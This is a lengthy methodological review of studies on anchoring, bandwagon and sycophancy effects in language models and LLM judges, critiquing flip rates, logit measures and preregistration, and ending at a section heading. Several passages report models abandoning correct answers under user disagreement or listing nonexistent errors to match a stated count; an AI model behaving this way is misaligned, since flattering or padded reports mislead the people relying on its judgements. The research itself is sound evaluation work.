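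The full range probably exaggerates how much the underlying effect varies. The index divides by the gap between the anchors, so noise affects it more when they are close together. A random difference of 20 between two estimates changes the index by 0.1 if the anchors are 200 apart, but by 1.0 if they are 20 apart. Some of the negative values and some of those above 1 may be noise. The extremes of 2,430 results are also a poor guide to where most of them lie. But some of the variation is informative. If comparison questions shift estimates and incidental numbers don't, averaging the two would hide that difference.

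Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real. The exercise is still a good reason to treat any single figure, including GPT-4o's 0.340, as specific to one set of questions, anchors and wordings.

Vaccaro proposes preregistration as a remedy. Recruitment costs limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try on people, but testing another version on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, and the discarded versions don't appear in the published paper. If each version had a 5% chance of a false positive and the versions were independent, trying 20 would produce at least one false positive 64% of the time.

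Under the proposed template, researchers must register the exact model versions, full prompts, settings and rules for excluding answers, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The disclosure answers the objection that researchers could try many versions and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro acknowledges that it depends on honesty, but researchers take a greater risk by making a false statement on the record than by saying nothing.

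The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who distrusts a result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that rerunning published code confirms only the version the researcher chose to publish. Reviewers and other researchers would have to test the alternatives, and they seldom have the time or the budget.

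The plan for Jhang's experiment appeared on October 22, 2026, and the final paper covers all six configurations, including those that failed the screening. The Codex program updated itself before the main run, so a version check blocked the run. Jhang had to install the registered version separately and publish an amendment.

Preregistration doesn't make a result general, however. Jhang's plan fixed the anchors at 1.5 times the truth and the truth divided by 1.5, so the low index for gpt-oss-120b may not hold for an anchor ten times too high. Vaccaro suggests registering the whole set of versions in advance, with a rule for combining them, and reporting every result. Language models are cheap to test, which makes selective reporting easy but also makes this approach affordable. It would cost far more with human participants.

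## The same anchor on known facts and on invented quantities

Jhang dropped models from the formal anchoring test if they already knew too many of the answers. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) instead varied whether a model could know the answers. Its benchmark, PsyAgentBench, reruns classic psychology experiments on language models, using either textbook content or invented content with the same structure. The prompt either names the experiment or presents the task as routine. In the anchoring experiment, the textbook questions are about general-knowledge quantities and the invented ones are about made-up commodities.

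Bose also varied a one-sentence persona, which was either sceptical and independent-minded or warm and cooperative. The anchoring experiment used only gpt-oss-120b, the open OpenAI model that Jhang also tested. Each cell of the table shows the median anchoring index over 150 to 160 items.

| Quantity | Experiment named in prompt? | Sceptical persona | No persona | Cooperative persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
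| Known fact | No | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Known fact | Yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Invented | No | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.955 |
| Invented | Yes | 0.980 | 1.010 | 1.005 |

The model's estimates of invented quantities moved about as far as the anchors did, but its estimates of known facts typically didn't move at all. Bose reports that people's estimates move about 0.49 times as far as the anchors. Naming the anchoring experiment in the prompt made little difference, although the same model conformed to a scripted group only when the prompt named the conformity experiment.

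The median would be zero even if the anchors had shifted four answers in ten. Bose used medians because 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above an implausibly small anchor, and a few such answers would dominate an average.

### Total anchoring or the only number available

Bose gives equal weight to two readings of an index near 1, that the model anchored completely or that it sensibly used the only information it had. Suppose someone asks you whether a tonne of veldrin costs more or less than 400 crowns, and then what it costs. If you have never heard of veldrin, an answer near 400 is reasonable.

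The formula for weighing a source against one's own estimate leads to the same conclusion. The right weight for the anchor is close to 1 for an invented quantity, where the model's own error is very large, and 0 for a fact the model knows exactly. A good reasoner who took the anchors to be somewhat informative would therefore produce Bose's results, but so would a model that repeats any number it sees when it has no answer of its own.

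Telling the model that the number came from a random generator would help to separate these explanations. When Jhang did this with real quantities, gpt-oss-120b's single estimates barely moved. That is mild evidence against indiscriminate copying, but the model knew something about those quantities. With an invented quantity, a random anchor should ideally get a weight of 0, but if the model has to name a figure, repeating the anchor is no worse than any other answer. It would be better to let the model decline or give a range, since a narrow range around a random number would clearly be a mistake.

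Bose acknowledges that the experiment had no questions the model could partly answer. It therefore seems premature for Bose to conclude that the model lacks the partial reliance on anchors that people show when they have partial knowledge. Such questions would be the most informative. If the model's own guess is about as reliable as the anchor, the right weight on the anchor is 0.5, close to the human 0.49.

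### When the model has read about the experiment

Another disadvantage of textbook content is that the model may know both the fact and the experiment. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall questions, understood how the answers were scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model that recognised the wheel of fortune experiment could similarly answer 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65, and the experimenter would report human-like anchoring.

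*Anchors in the Machine* includes the original question about African countries in the United Nations but leaves it out of the averages because models may recall the published result. The results show that such recall is hard to recognise. The small model gemma-2b gave average estimates of 25.7% after the low anchor and 52.5% after the high one, fairly close to the human medians. But it gave similar estimates, 23.4% and 52.1%, when the question was about South American countries, which has no famous result to recall. The resemblance to the human medians is therefore weak evidence of recall. Llama-2-7b's estimates for the original question were 0.1% and 63.0%, far from the human medians.

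There is also some evidence that recognising a study may have less effect on models' answers than feared. *CogGym* (2026) asked models to name the source paper from the experimental materials, without internet access. Proprietary models gave the exact title 3.26% of the time and open ones 0.11%, and recognition didn't seem to affect how closely their answers fitted the human data. However, a model could know Asch's result without knowing the paper's exact title. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through 12 foundational studies and found limited and inconsistent agreement with the human results, whereas models that simply recited the published findings would have agreed much better.

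Invented content removes both kinds of memory, but it also leaves the model with no information about the answer except the anchor. Obscure real facts, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter, are a better compromise because a model can make its own estimate from general information about steel and towers.

### Being sure and being right

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, measured a model's confidence separately from its accuracy, using 50 questions from a public collection of human anchoring studies. They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three from each family: a base model trained only to predict text, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

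The anchor was an irrelevant sentence. "The slot machine stopped on 64" came before a question about Gandhi's age at death, for example, with 79 as the high anchor. Instead of collecting written answers, Owusu and Feldman calculated the probability each model gave to nine candidate answers, here ages from 64 to 79. From these they calculated three quantities:

- certainty: the highest probability of any candidate on the clean prompt
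- error: the distance between the model's average estimate on the clean prompt and the true value, as a proportion of the true value
- shift: half the sum of the absolute changes in the nine probabilities when the anchor is added

If an anchor moves 10 percentage points of probability from 70 to 64 and changes nothing else, the shift is 0.10.

Across 600 observations, an increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a shift 0.037 smaller. Error had no significant effect once the analysis included certainty (p = 0.48). A model that answers with high certainty that Gandhi died at 70 should therefore shift about as little in response to the slot machine's number as one that gives the correct answer, 78, with the same certainty. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions.

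The link was stronger in the models with further training. The pooled coefficient for the base models was −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.072 lower for the instruction-tuned models and another 0.054 lower for the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

Owusu and Feldman also report coefficients for individual models, from −0.017 to −0.084, but these are hard to interpret. The regressions give each question its own baseline, and each model has only one certainty value per question, so the baseline should absorb the certainty completely and make its effect impossible to estimate. The pooled results don't have this problem because certainty on the same question varies between models.

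The shift measure also counts movement both towards and away from the anchor. Overall, 82.5% of the average estimates moved towards the anchor, but the figure was only 50%, or chance level, for the instruction-tuned Qwen model with low anchors. Certainty may partly predict how stable an answer is when the prompt changes in any way.

A further problem comes from the way models turn scores into probabilities. A model calculates a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. With two options, the probability of the favoured one depends only on its lead d, the difference between the two logits:

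probability = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>)

Suppose an anchor always reduces that lead by exactly 1:

| Probability on clean prompt | Probability with anchor | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The anchor's pull is equally strong in every row, but the shift is about 14 times larger in the first row than in the last. Certainty would therefore predict a smaller shift even if it did nothing to protect the model. Certainty still helps predict which answers a stray number might change. But a small shift in a confident answer doesn't show that the model resisted the anchor, because the same pull could have changed a less certain answer.

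### Which changed answers the cue caused

Experimenters who have only the written answers have to infer how many changed because of the cue. Suppose a model answers 100 invented two-option questions, first without a cue and then with one that always favours the wrong option. It gets 80 right without the cue and 70 with it. Sixteen answers changed from right to wrong, and six changed from wrong to right.

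As before, the 10-point fall in accuracy understates how many answers moved to the cued option. The flip rate is 16% of all questions, or 20% of the 80 that could flip, since the other 20 answers were already the cued option. The flip rate also leaves out any of those 20 answers that the model would have changed by chance without the cue.

Next, the experimenter runs the clean prompt again, and 5 of the 80 right answers change to the same wrong option without any cue. The cue therefore accounts for about 16 − 5 = 11 flips, or 14% of the 80, though the subtraction doesn't show which 11. With samples this small, the margin of error is about 8 flips either way. Repeating the clean prompt many times would reduce the margin only to about 7, and adding more questions would improve the estimate more.

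The repeat also explains most of the six answers that went from wrong to right. Two clean runs with the same setup should have about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so we should expect about five wrong answers to become right by chance. That leaves one, so the cue's net effect is 11 − 1 = 10, the same as the fall in accuracy. Random changes cancel out on average in an accuracy score, but a raw flip rate includes those that happen to go towards the cue.

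Many answers can change in both directions even without a biasing cue. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared a small model's answers to original and paraphrased school science questions. With the paraphrases, 149 answers went from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, although about 10% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. At temperature 0, running an identical prompt twice reveals almost no random change, so a neutral cue or a harmless rewording gives a better estimate of how many answers change without a biasing cue.

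Some experiments on other kinds of pressure already include this check. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added cues, such as a sentence about what people preferred in a survey, to forced choices between two options. The cues moved the choice rates by 12 to 18 points on average, while rerunning the prompts without cues moved them by only 1.1 to 2.5. These are changes in overall rates, so individual answers may have varied more. The researchers also tested a version of each cue that favoured the other option, which showed that some cues backfired. In one set of life-and-death dilemmas, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue, and a score that counts only moves to the cued option would miss them.

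### Splitting the questions by how settled the answer is

Running the clean prompt many times also shows which questions the model answers consistently. Suppose the experimenter asks each question another 20 times without the cue and sorts the 80 right answers by how often the model repeats them. The expected number of flips by chance is the number of questions multiplied by the average share of wrong answers. The numbers below continue the invented example.

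| Right on the 20 extra runs | Questions | Flips with cue | Flips expected by chance | Flips due to cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 85% on average | 12 | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 60% on average | 8 | 6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Total | 80 | 16 | 5 | 11 |

The cue changed about 7% of the settled answers and 35% of the others. Still, more than a third of the answers it changed were settled ones, because there are so many of them. The extra runs need to be separate from the run that selected the 80, because otherwise lucky answers would make some questions look more settled than they are.

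Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern in real models. They had a user disagree with a model's verdict on a moral question, then replayed the conversation without the disagreement. They measured the effect as the difference between the two versions in how often the verdict changed. Across ten models, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's earlier verdicts on the question were divided than when all 21 agreed. Yet in the three models this opinion moved most, questions with unanimous verdicts contributed about half of the total effect.

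Twenty-one matching answers don't prove that a model is certain, because one that gives the other answer 13% of the time would still match on all 21 about once in twenty attempts. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, took 100 clean answers per question from six open models and 50 from GPT-5.4. They then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. On economics questions, the models switched to it 10.1% of the time on average if their clean answers had all agreed, and 37.6% if they hadn't. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. Some of the extra switching may be random, because an unsure model could already have been choosing the suggested option some of the time.

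A model can be consistently wrong, so a consistent answer doesn't prove that the model knows the fact. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and found that the answers that changed were mostly those where the two leading options had similar probabilities. This held even among questions that a model got wrong in every order.

When experimenters know the correct answer, they can separate harmful flips from helpful ones. On arithmetic questions, Huang and Zhang found that disagreement made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, mostly because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that an instruction to guard against a cue reduced harmful flips from 18% to 5% but also reduced corrections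 of wrong verdicts from 30% to 12%, a loss that a single flip rate would have counted as an improvement.

### Measuring a pull that leaves the answer unchanged

For each prompt, *Anchors in the Machine* calculates the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, scales these 101 probabilities to add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

expected estimate = sum of (answer × probability of that answer)

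Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the answer 30% and 0.40 to the answer 50%, so its expected estimate is 38%. A high anchor changes the probabilities to 0.52 and 0.48. The most probable answer is still 30%, so the model still answers 30% at temperature 0, but its expected estimate rises to 39.6%.

With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift over the six models was 7.17 percentage points, an anchoring index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The comparison is rough because the models answered five questions other than the one used in that experiment, and they were small and already old in 2025 (one was GPT-2). The scaling also hides any tendency to write something other than a percentage.

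Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used the logits themselves. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct value and both anchors. The clean prompt contained the same slot-machine sentence with a string of Xs in place of the number. The Xs took up as many tokens as the number, which makes this a neutral cue. The score compares two options:

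m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option

Δm = m with the anchor − m with the Xs

A negative Δm means the anchor option has gained on the correct one. If the correct option leads by 5 and Δm is −2.29, it still leads by 2.71, so the choice between the two stays the same. But the odds in its favour fall from about 148 to 1 to about 15 to 1.

The table gives the average Δm and the average change in the expected estimate, as a percentage of the range of the options.

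| Model | Δm, low anchor | Δm, high anchor | Estimate, low anchor | Estimate, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.28 | −2.29 | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −3.69 | −7.10 | −14.1% | +20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.31 | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.78 | −1.41 | −6.3% | +2.3% |

All four models moved towards the anchors on both measures, but the measures aren't interchangeable. With high anchors, the instruction-tuned Llama had a Δm more than four times that of the base version but a smaller change in its estimate. Across questions, the correlation between the two measures was 0.18 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.75 for the base version. This may be because Δm covers only two of the nine options, so it can change a lot while the model favours a third. Some models may also have logits that are generally further apart,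 so the same Δm would mean less in those models.

Δm also can't distinguish a changed estimate from repetition. Seeing 49 in the prompt might make a model more likely to choose 49 without raising its estimate of the true value. If the estimate has moved, nearby options such as 45 should also become more likely.

The number of options also matters. Both anchors moved the instruction-tuned Qwen's estimate in the expected direction on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two. With two options, the high anchor also lowered the average estimate, so a two-option test could have suggested that this model's estimates move away from anchors.

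Δm measures an anchor's pull on the logits, before they are converted to probabilities, so it could settle whether confident models resist anchors. If Owusu and Feldman's analysis were repeated with Δm and greater certainty still went with a weaker pull, the conversion to probabilities would not fully explain the resistance.

Experimenters can't see the logits of many commercial models, so they have to estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. Detecting a change in a confident answer can take many repetitions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 99% to 97%, an experimenter would need about 760 answers to each version of the prompt.

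## Earlier scores and stated majorities shown to a model that grades

Companies use judge models to score other models' answers, filter content and decide whether a draft needs another revision. The judge's prompt often includes the result of an earlier evaluation, such as a score of 2.5 out of 5, and may also include the number of people who liked an answer. Anchors and reported majorities therefore occur in ordinary grading, where a changed score can lead a system to reject a good text.

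People usually ask a second judge to get a second opinion. Suppose the first judge gives a text 2 and the second would give it 4, for an average of 3. If the second judge sees the 2 and moves a quarter of the way towards it, its score is 3.5 and the average falls to 2.75. The first judge's opinion now has a weight of 62.5% in the average instead of 50%.

### A low earlier score

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured this shift in eight judge models. They used 20 texts by GPT-5.2, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three conditions:

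- C0: the task, the text and the scoring criteria
- C1: the same, plus a note that the text is a revision
- C2: the same, plus the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score

The earlier score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, always below the threshold because a real system wouldn't send an accepted text back for revision. The prompt presented this score as genuine. Each judge scored every text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 calls. The table compares C2 with C0.

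| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
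| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in C2, though for Llama-3.3-70B the difference is too small to matter. The intervals come from resampling the 20 texts, not the individual calls, so Claude's wide interval means its shift varied a lot from text to text. Scores fell by an average of 0.05 for code review and about 0.3 for each of the other three task types.

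Some texts scored close to 5 in C0, so their scores had little room to rise. To check whether this explained the result, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 judge-text pairs with an average C0 score from 3 to 4.5. Scores still fell in 50 of these pairs, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227.

### The number or the news of a rejection

Besides the earlier score, C2 adds the attempt number and changes the layout of the block, so Kapetanovic and colleagues don't attribute the difference between C1 and C2 to the score's numerical value alone. "Attempt: 4" suggests three failures, which might lower a score by itself. Any earlier score below 4 also implies that another judge rejected the text, whether the score was 1.0 or 3.9. A better control would keep the whole block and replace the earlier score with an irrelevant number, such as a document code.

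We can still partly test for anchoring without that control by checking whether a higher earlier score leads to a higher new one. The slope of the new score against the earlier one is a form of anchoring index, since it gives the change in the new score per point of change in the earlier one. Kapetanovic and colleagues report this slope for GPT-4.1 on one summarisation text, with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. They also tested two added instructions.

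| Added instruction | Score in C0 | Score in C2 | Change | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Analyse each criterion before scoring | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Disregard earlier scores and revision details | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

When the prompt has no added instruction, the earlier scores could account for the whole change. The four scores average 2.475. If a judge gave that average a weight of 0.267 and its own score of 4.245 the remaining 0.733, its score would change by 0.267 × (2.475 − 4.245) = −0.47, close to the actual −0.43.

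With the instruction to disregard earlier scores, the slope was practically zero, so the size of the number no longer mattered. But the score still fell by 0.457, so something else in the block must have lowered it, perhaps the statement that the text had failed before. The instruction raised the C2 score from 3.817 to 4.043, but the C0 score rose by slightly more, so the C2 increase alone doesn't show that the instruction worked.

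A probe of a creative-writing text also suggests that the presence of the block affects the score. GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 in C0, 4.80 in C1 and 4.358 in C2. The probability that its score began with a 4 rose from 0.074 in C0 to 1.000 in C2, and hardly varied with the earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response. However, 4.2 and 4.5 have the same first digit, so the size of the earlier score may have had some effect here too. Both analyses cover a single text, and the two larger Llama models showed little or no such pattern.

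### An earlier label that might be right

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a compliance system for messaging campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes in C0 and 23.0% in C1, but only 11.3% when it saw the classifier's wrong label.

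The experimenters made up a wrong earlier label for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. Showing GPT-4.1 these labels lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without them (condition C0), it switched 17 to the made-up label, a flip rate of 10.2%. When the prompt included an instruction to disregard the earlier information, accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the wrong label. The same instruction did not reduce the total shift on the summarisation text.

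These are real errors, but the experiment shows only the harm an earlier label can do, because GPT-4.1 never saw a correct one. The C0 results imply that GPT-4.1 labelled about 215 of the 441 messages (49%) correctly without seeing a label, while the old classifier got 219 right. It is reasonable for a judge to consider labels from a source about as accurate as itself, and in ordinary use about half of those labels would be correct. They would still be worth less than an independent opinion, since GPT-4.1 made 66% of the classifier's mistakes even without seeing its labels. Showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's actual labels for all 441 messages would show whether the gains outweigh the losses.

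### A stated number of errors

A number in the prompt distorts the results more when the evaluation rewards the model for repeating it. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. Each passage had three to seven errors according to a human annotator. One prompt asked only whether there were any errors. Others stated that the text contained exactly N errors, where N was the true number, two more or two fewer.

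The high and low numbers differ by four, so dividing the change in the reported count by four gives the anchoring index. The table also shows two scores, each without a number in the prompt and with the true number. Count-F1 compares only the number of errors reported with the true number:

Count-F1 = 2 × the smaller of the two numbers / their sum

The correction score measures how far the model's corrections overlap with the annotator's.

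| Model | Anchoring index | Count-F1, no number | Count-F1, true number | Correction score, no number | Correction score, true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.364 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.582 | 0.988 | 0.201 | 0.202 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.858 | 0.999 | 0.434 | 0.461 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.758 | 0.993 | 0.277 | 0.509 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.269 | 0.253 |
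| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.04 | 0.582 | 0.599 | 0.246 | 0.342 |

A model that reports four errors in a passage containing four gets a perfect Count-F1, even if none of the errors it reports are real. GPT-5.4 normally listed about seven errors too many. When the prompt gave the true number, its Count-F1 rose from 0.582 to 0.988, but its corrections did not improve. Giving it a number that was two too high still raised its Count-F1 to 0.821.

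In a passage where an annotator had marked four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, it listed six, but the five it added were a correctly used article and four spaces before punctuation marks. Yang says the spaces did not exist, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reported similar spacing errors in another passage when its prompt gave no number, so the stored text may have contained them. Either way, GPT-4o reached six without finding the other three errors the annotator had marked.

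Unlike the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made better corrections when given the true number, and its score rose further, to 0.559, with the number that was too low. The correction score penalises false alarms more than missed errors, so Sonnet probably gained by leaving out its weakest suggestions. In a second test on 83 of the passages, the models had to write out the corrected text. Stating the true number raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average and the correction score by 0.04.

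Yang doesn't claim that this is anchoring in the psychological sense. A user who states that a text contains exactly six errors and asks for all of them is in effect asking for six, and a model that follows instructions would list six. The low indices for the Gemini models aren't clear evidence of resistance either. Those models reported two or three errors too few under every prompt, and may simply have a high threshold for reporting errors.

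### From a fixed 85% to a random majority

The standard bandwagon test for judge models comes from *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the CoBBLEr benchmark. The judge compares two answers to a question, labeled System Star and System Square. The prompt includes a made-up statistic, such as "85% of people believe that System Star is better." The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the system named in the statistic.

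ChatGPT scored 0.86, Vicuna 0.81 and GPT-4 0.00. These models are dated, but the baseline still matters because later tests build on this template. Koo and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and gave 0.25 as the score for random choice, which makes sense if the judge has to follow the stated majority in both orders. A good judge doesn't choose at random, though. If the majority switches to the other answer when the order changes, a judge that always prefers the same answer will agree with it in only one order and score 0. If the majority stays with one answer, that judge will agree with it on about half the pairs and score about 0.5. GPT-4's score suggests that the majority switched, so the proper target is 0, not 0.25.

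LLaMA 65B scored 0.00 too, but it was one of several models that often failed to give a valid answer. People scored 0.47, which Koo and colleagues interpret as a weaker bandwagon effect than in most of the models. This comparison is also uncertain, because if each person saw a pair only once, random choice would give 0.5 and the 0.47 would show no effect.

Sumita and colleagues changed the template so that the percentage is a random number from 60 to 90, which prevents the result from depending on one figure. Their score requires a judge to follow the majority in both directions. GPT-4 scored 0.214, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing but well above the 0 that a consistent judge would get by ignoring the majority.

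### A false majority and judges that reason

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models trained to reason at length are better at resisting the majority. Two of their five judges were such models, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b, the latter a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's output. Each can be compared with an ordinary model from the same family, R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and R1-70b with Llama 3.3.

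The cue, a sentence such as "90% of people believe option A is better", always favoured the wrong option. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy before and after adding it, as well as a robustness rate, the share of judgements that stayed the same. The table gives the results for Emerton-DPO, a set of 100 answer pairs with the better answer labelled, and the average fall in accuracy over this and three similar sets.

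| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Robustness rate | Average fall, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

With two options, accuracy and the robustness rate together show how many answers changed in each direction. GPT-4o changed 19% of its answers and lost 11 points of accuracy, so 15% went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. For Llama 3.3, 61% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The changes from wrong to right again roughly indicate how much the answers vary at random.

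On average, each reasoning model that Wang and colleagues tested lost less accuracy on these sets than its non-reasoning counterpart. This suggests that reasoning gives some protection, although they conclude that it gives none. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, lost the least accuracy.

A few of the figures need checking. On a set of programming answers, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell by 30 points, but its robustness rate of 0.77 would mean that only 23% of its verdicts changed. A 30-point fall requires at least 30% of the verdicts to change, so the two figures are inconsistent unless they come from different sets of answers.

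The same cue had much less effect on factual questions with ten options:

| Questions | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Average robustness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Chemistry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| History | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Psychology | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

In chemistry, 41% of the answers changed but accuracy didn't. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.7 and chose from ten options, so many answers would probably have changed even without a cue. Accuracy on the clean prompt also varied, with R1-70b getting 37% of the mathematics questions right before the majority cue and 57% in the clean part of another test in the same paper. A robustness rate therefore needs a second clean run for comparison, just as a flip rate does.

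Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models do better than ordinary ones on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3, but in mathematics it lost 10 points when shown the cue, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 2. The history results can't resolve this because, for both reasoning models, they are identical to the psychology results on every measure, which looks like a copying error.

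One remedy was to show the judges five worked examples of resisting the cue. On Truthy-DPO, a set of answer pairs that differ in factual accuracy, this raised average accuracy under the cue from 0.47 to 0.74. But accuracy without any cue was only 0.64, so the examples did more than cancel the majority's influence. The judges may have learned to choose whichever answer the majority rejects, a rule that gives a perfect score when there are two options and the majority is always wrong.

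### When the label is itself a preference

Whether a judge should follow a majority depends partly on what the label records. Suppose the label for a pair of answers comes from one person's preference, and the prompt reports that 90% of people prefer A. If the report is true and that person is typical, A has a 90% chance of being the label. GPT-4o matched the labels in Emerton-DPO 76% of the time without help, so it would do better to follow such a report than its own judgement.

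As with the earlier medical and legal questions, a reported majority is much weaker evidence about a fact than about a preference, since most people have never studied university chemistry. So a judge that follows majorities on preferences and ignores them on chemistry may be behaving sensibly in both cases. In one explanation that fits this reading, DeepSeek-R1 first wrote that two answers contained the same facts, then took the 90% majority as a sign that it was missing something. Other people's preference is a reasonable tie-breaker between equally good answers, though Wang and colleagues present this explanation as conformity that only appears to be independent judgement.

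However, a dataset of "preferences" doesn't necessarily record anyone's preference. Orca-DPO, another of the four sets, comes from a collection of 12,859 pairs in which the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was assumed to be the better one, according to *Clean a Preference Dataset with JudgeLMTask and GPT4-turbo*, a tutorial from Argilla, which makes data-labelling software. When GPT-4-turbo graded the pairs again, it rated the other answer higher in about 2,000 and the two equal in about 4,000. A poll of human readers is only indirect evidence about such labels.

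Ties can lower the bandwagon score even if the judge never changes a preference. A judge with no preference between two answers will match the label half the time by guessing, but never if it follows a false majority. If 4,000 of the 12,859 pairs are ties, this alone would lower accuracy by about 16 points. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Orca-DPO fell by about that much (17 points), but the falls of 32 points for Llama 3.3 and 36 for DeepSeek-V3 are too large for ties alone to explain.

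Average accuracy fell by 38 points on Emerton-DPO, 26 on Orca-DPO, 19 on the programming answers and 17 on Truthy-DPO. Grading in the last two sets depends most on whether an answer is correct, so the smaller drops there fit the argument that stated majorities influence a model less on matters of fact.

The contrast with the ten-option questions is weaker support, because both the number of options and the type of label changed. Lyu and colleagues' questions also had factual labels but only two options, and the majority cue lowered accuracy on them much more. The format may therefore explain part of the difference. Jeong, Park and colleagues, in *The Comparative Trap*, found that judges favour long or authoritative-sounding answers more when comparing two answers than when scoring each one alone. A stated majority might also have more influence in a direct comparison.

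A cleaner test would keep the pairs and the cue the same and change only the question. The judge would first pick the answer most readers would prefer, then, in a separate call, the answer with fewer factual errors. A judge that treats the majority as evidence should follow it much more often on the first question than on the second.

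## Scripted participants who all give the same answer

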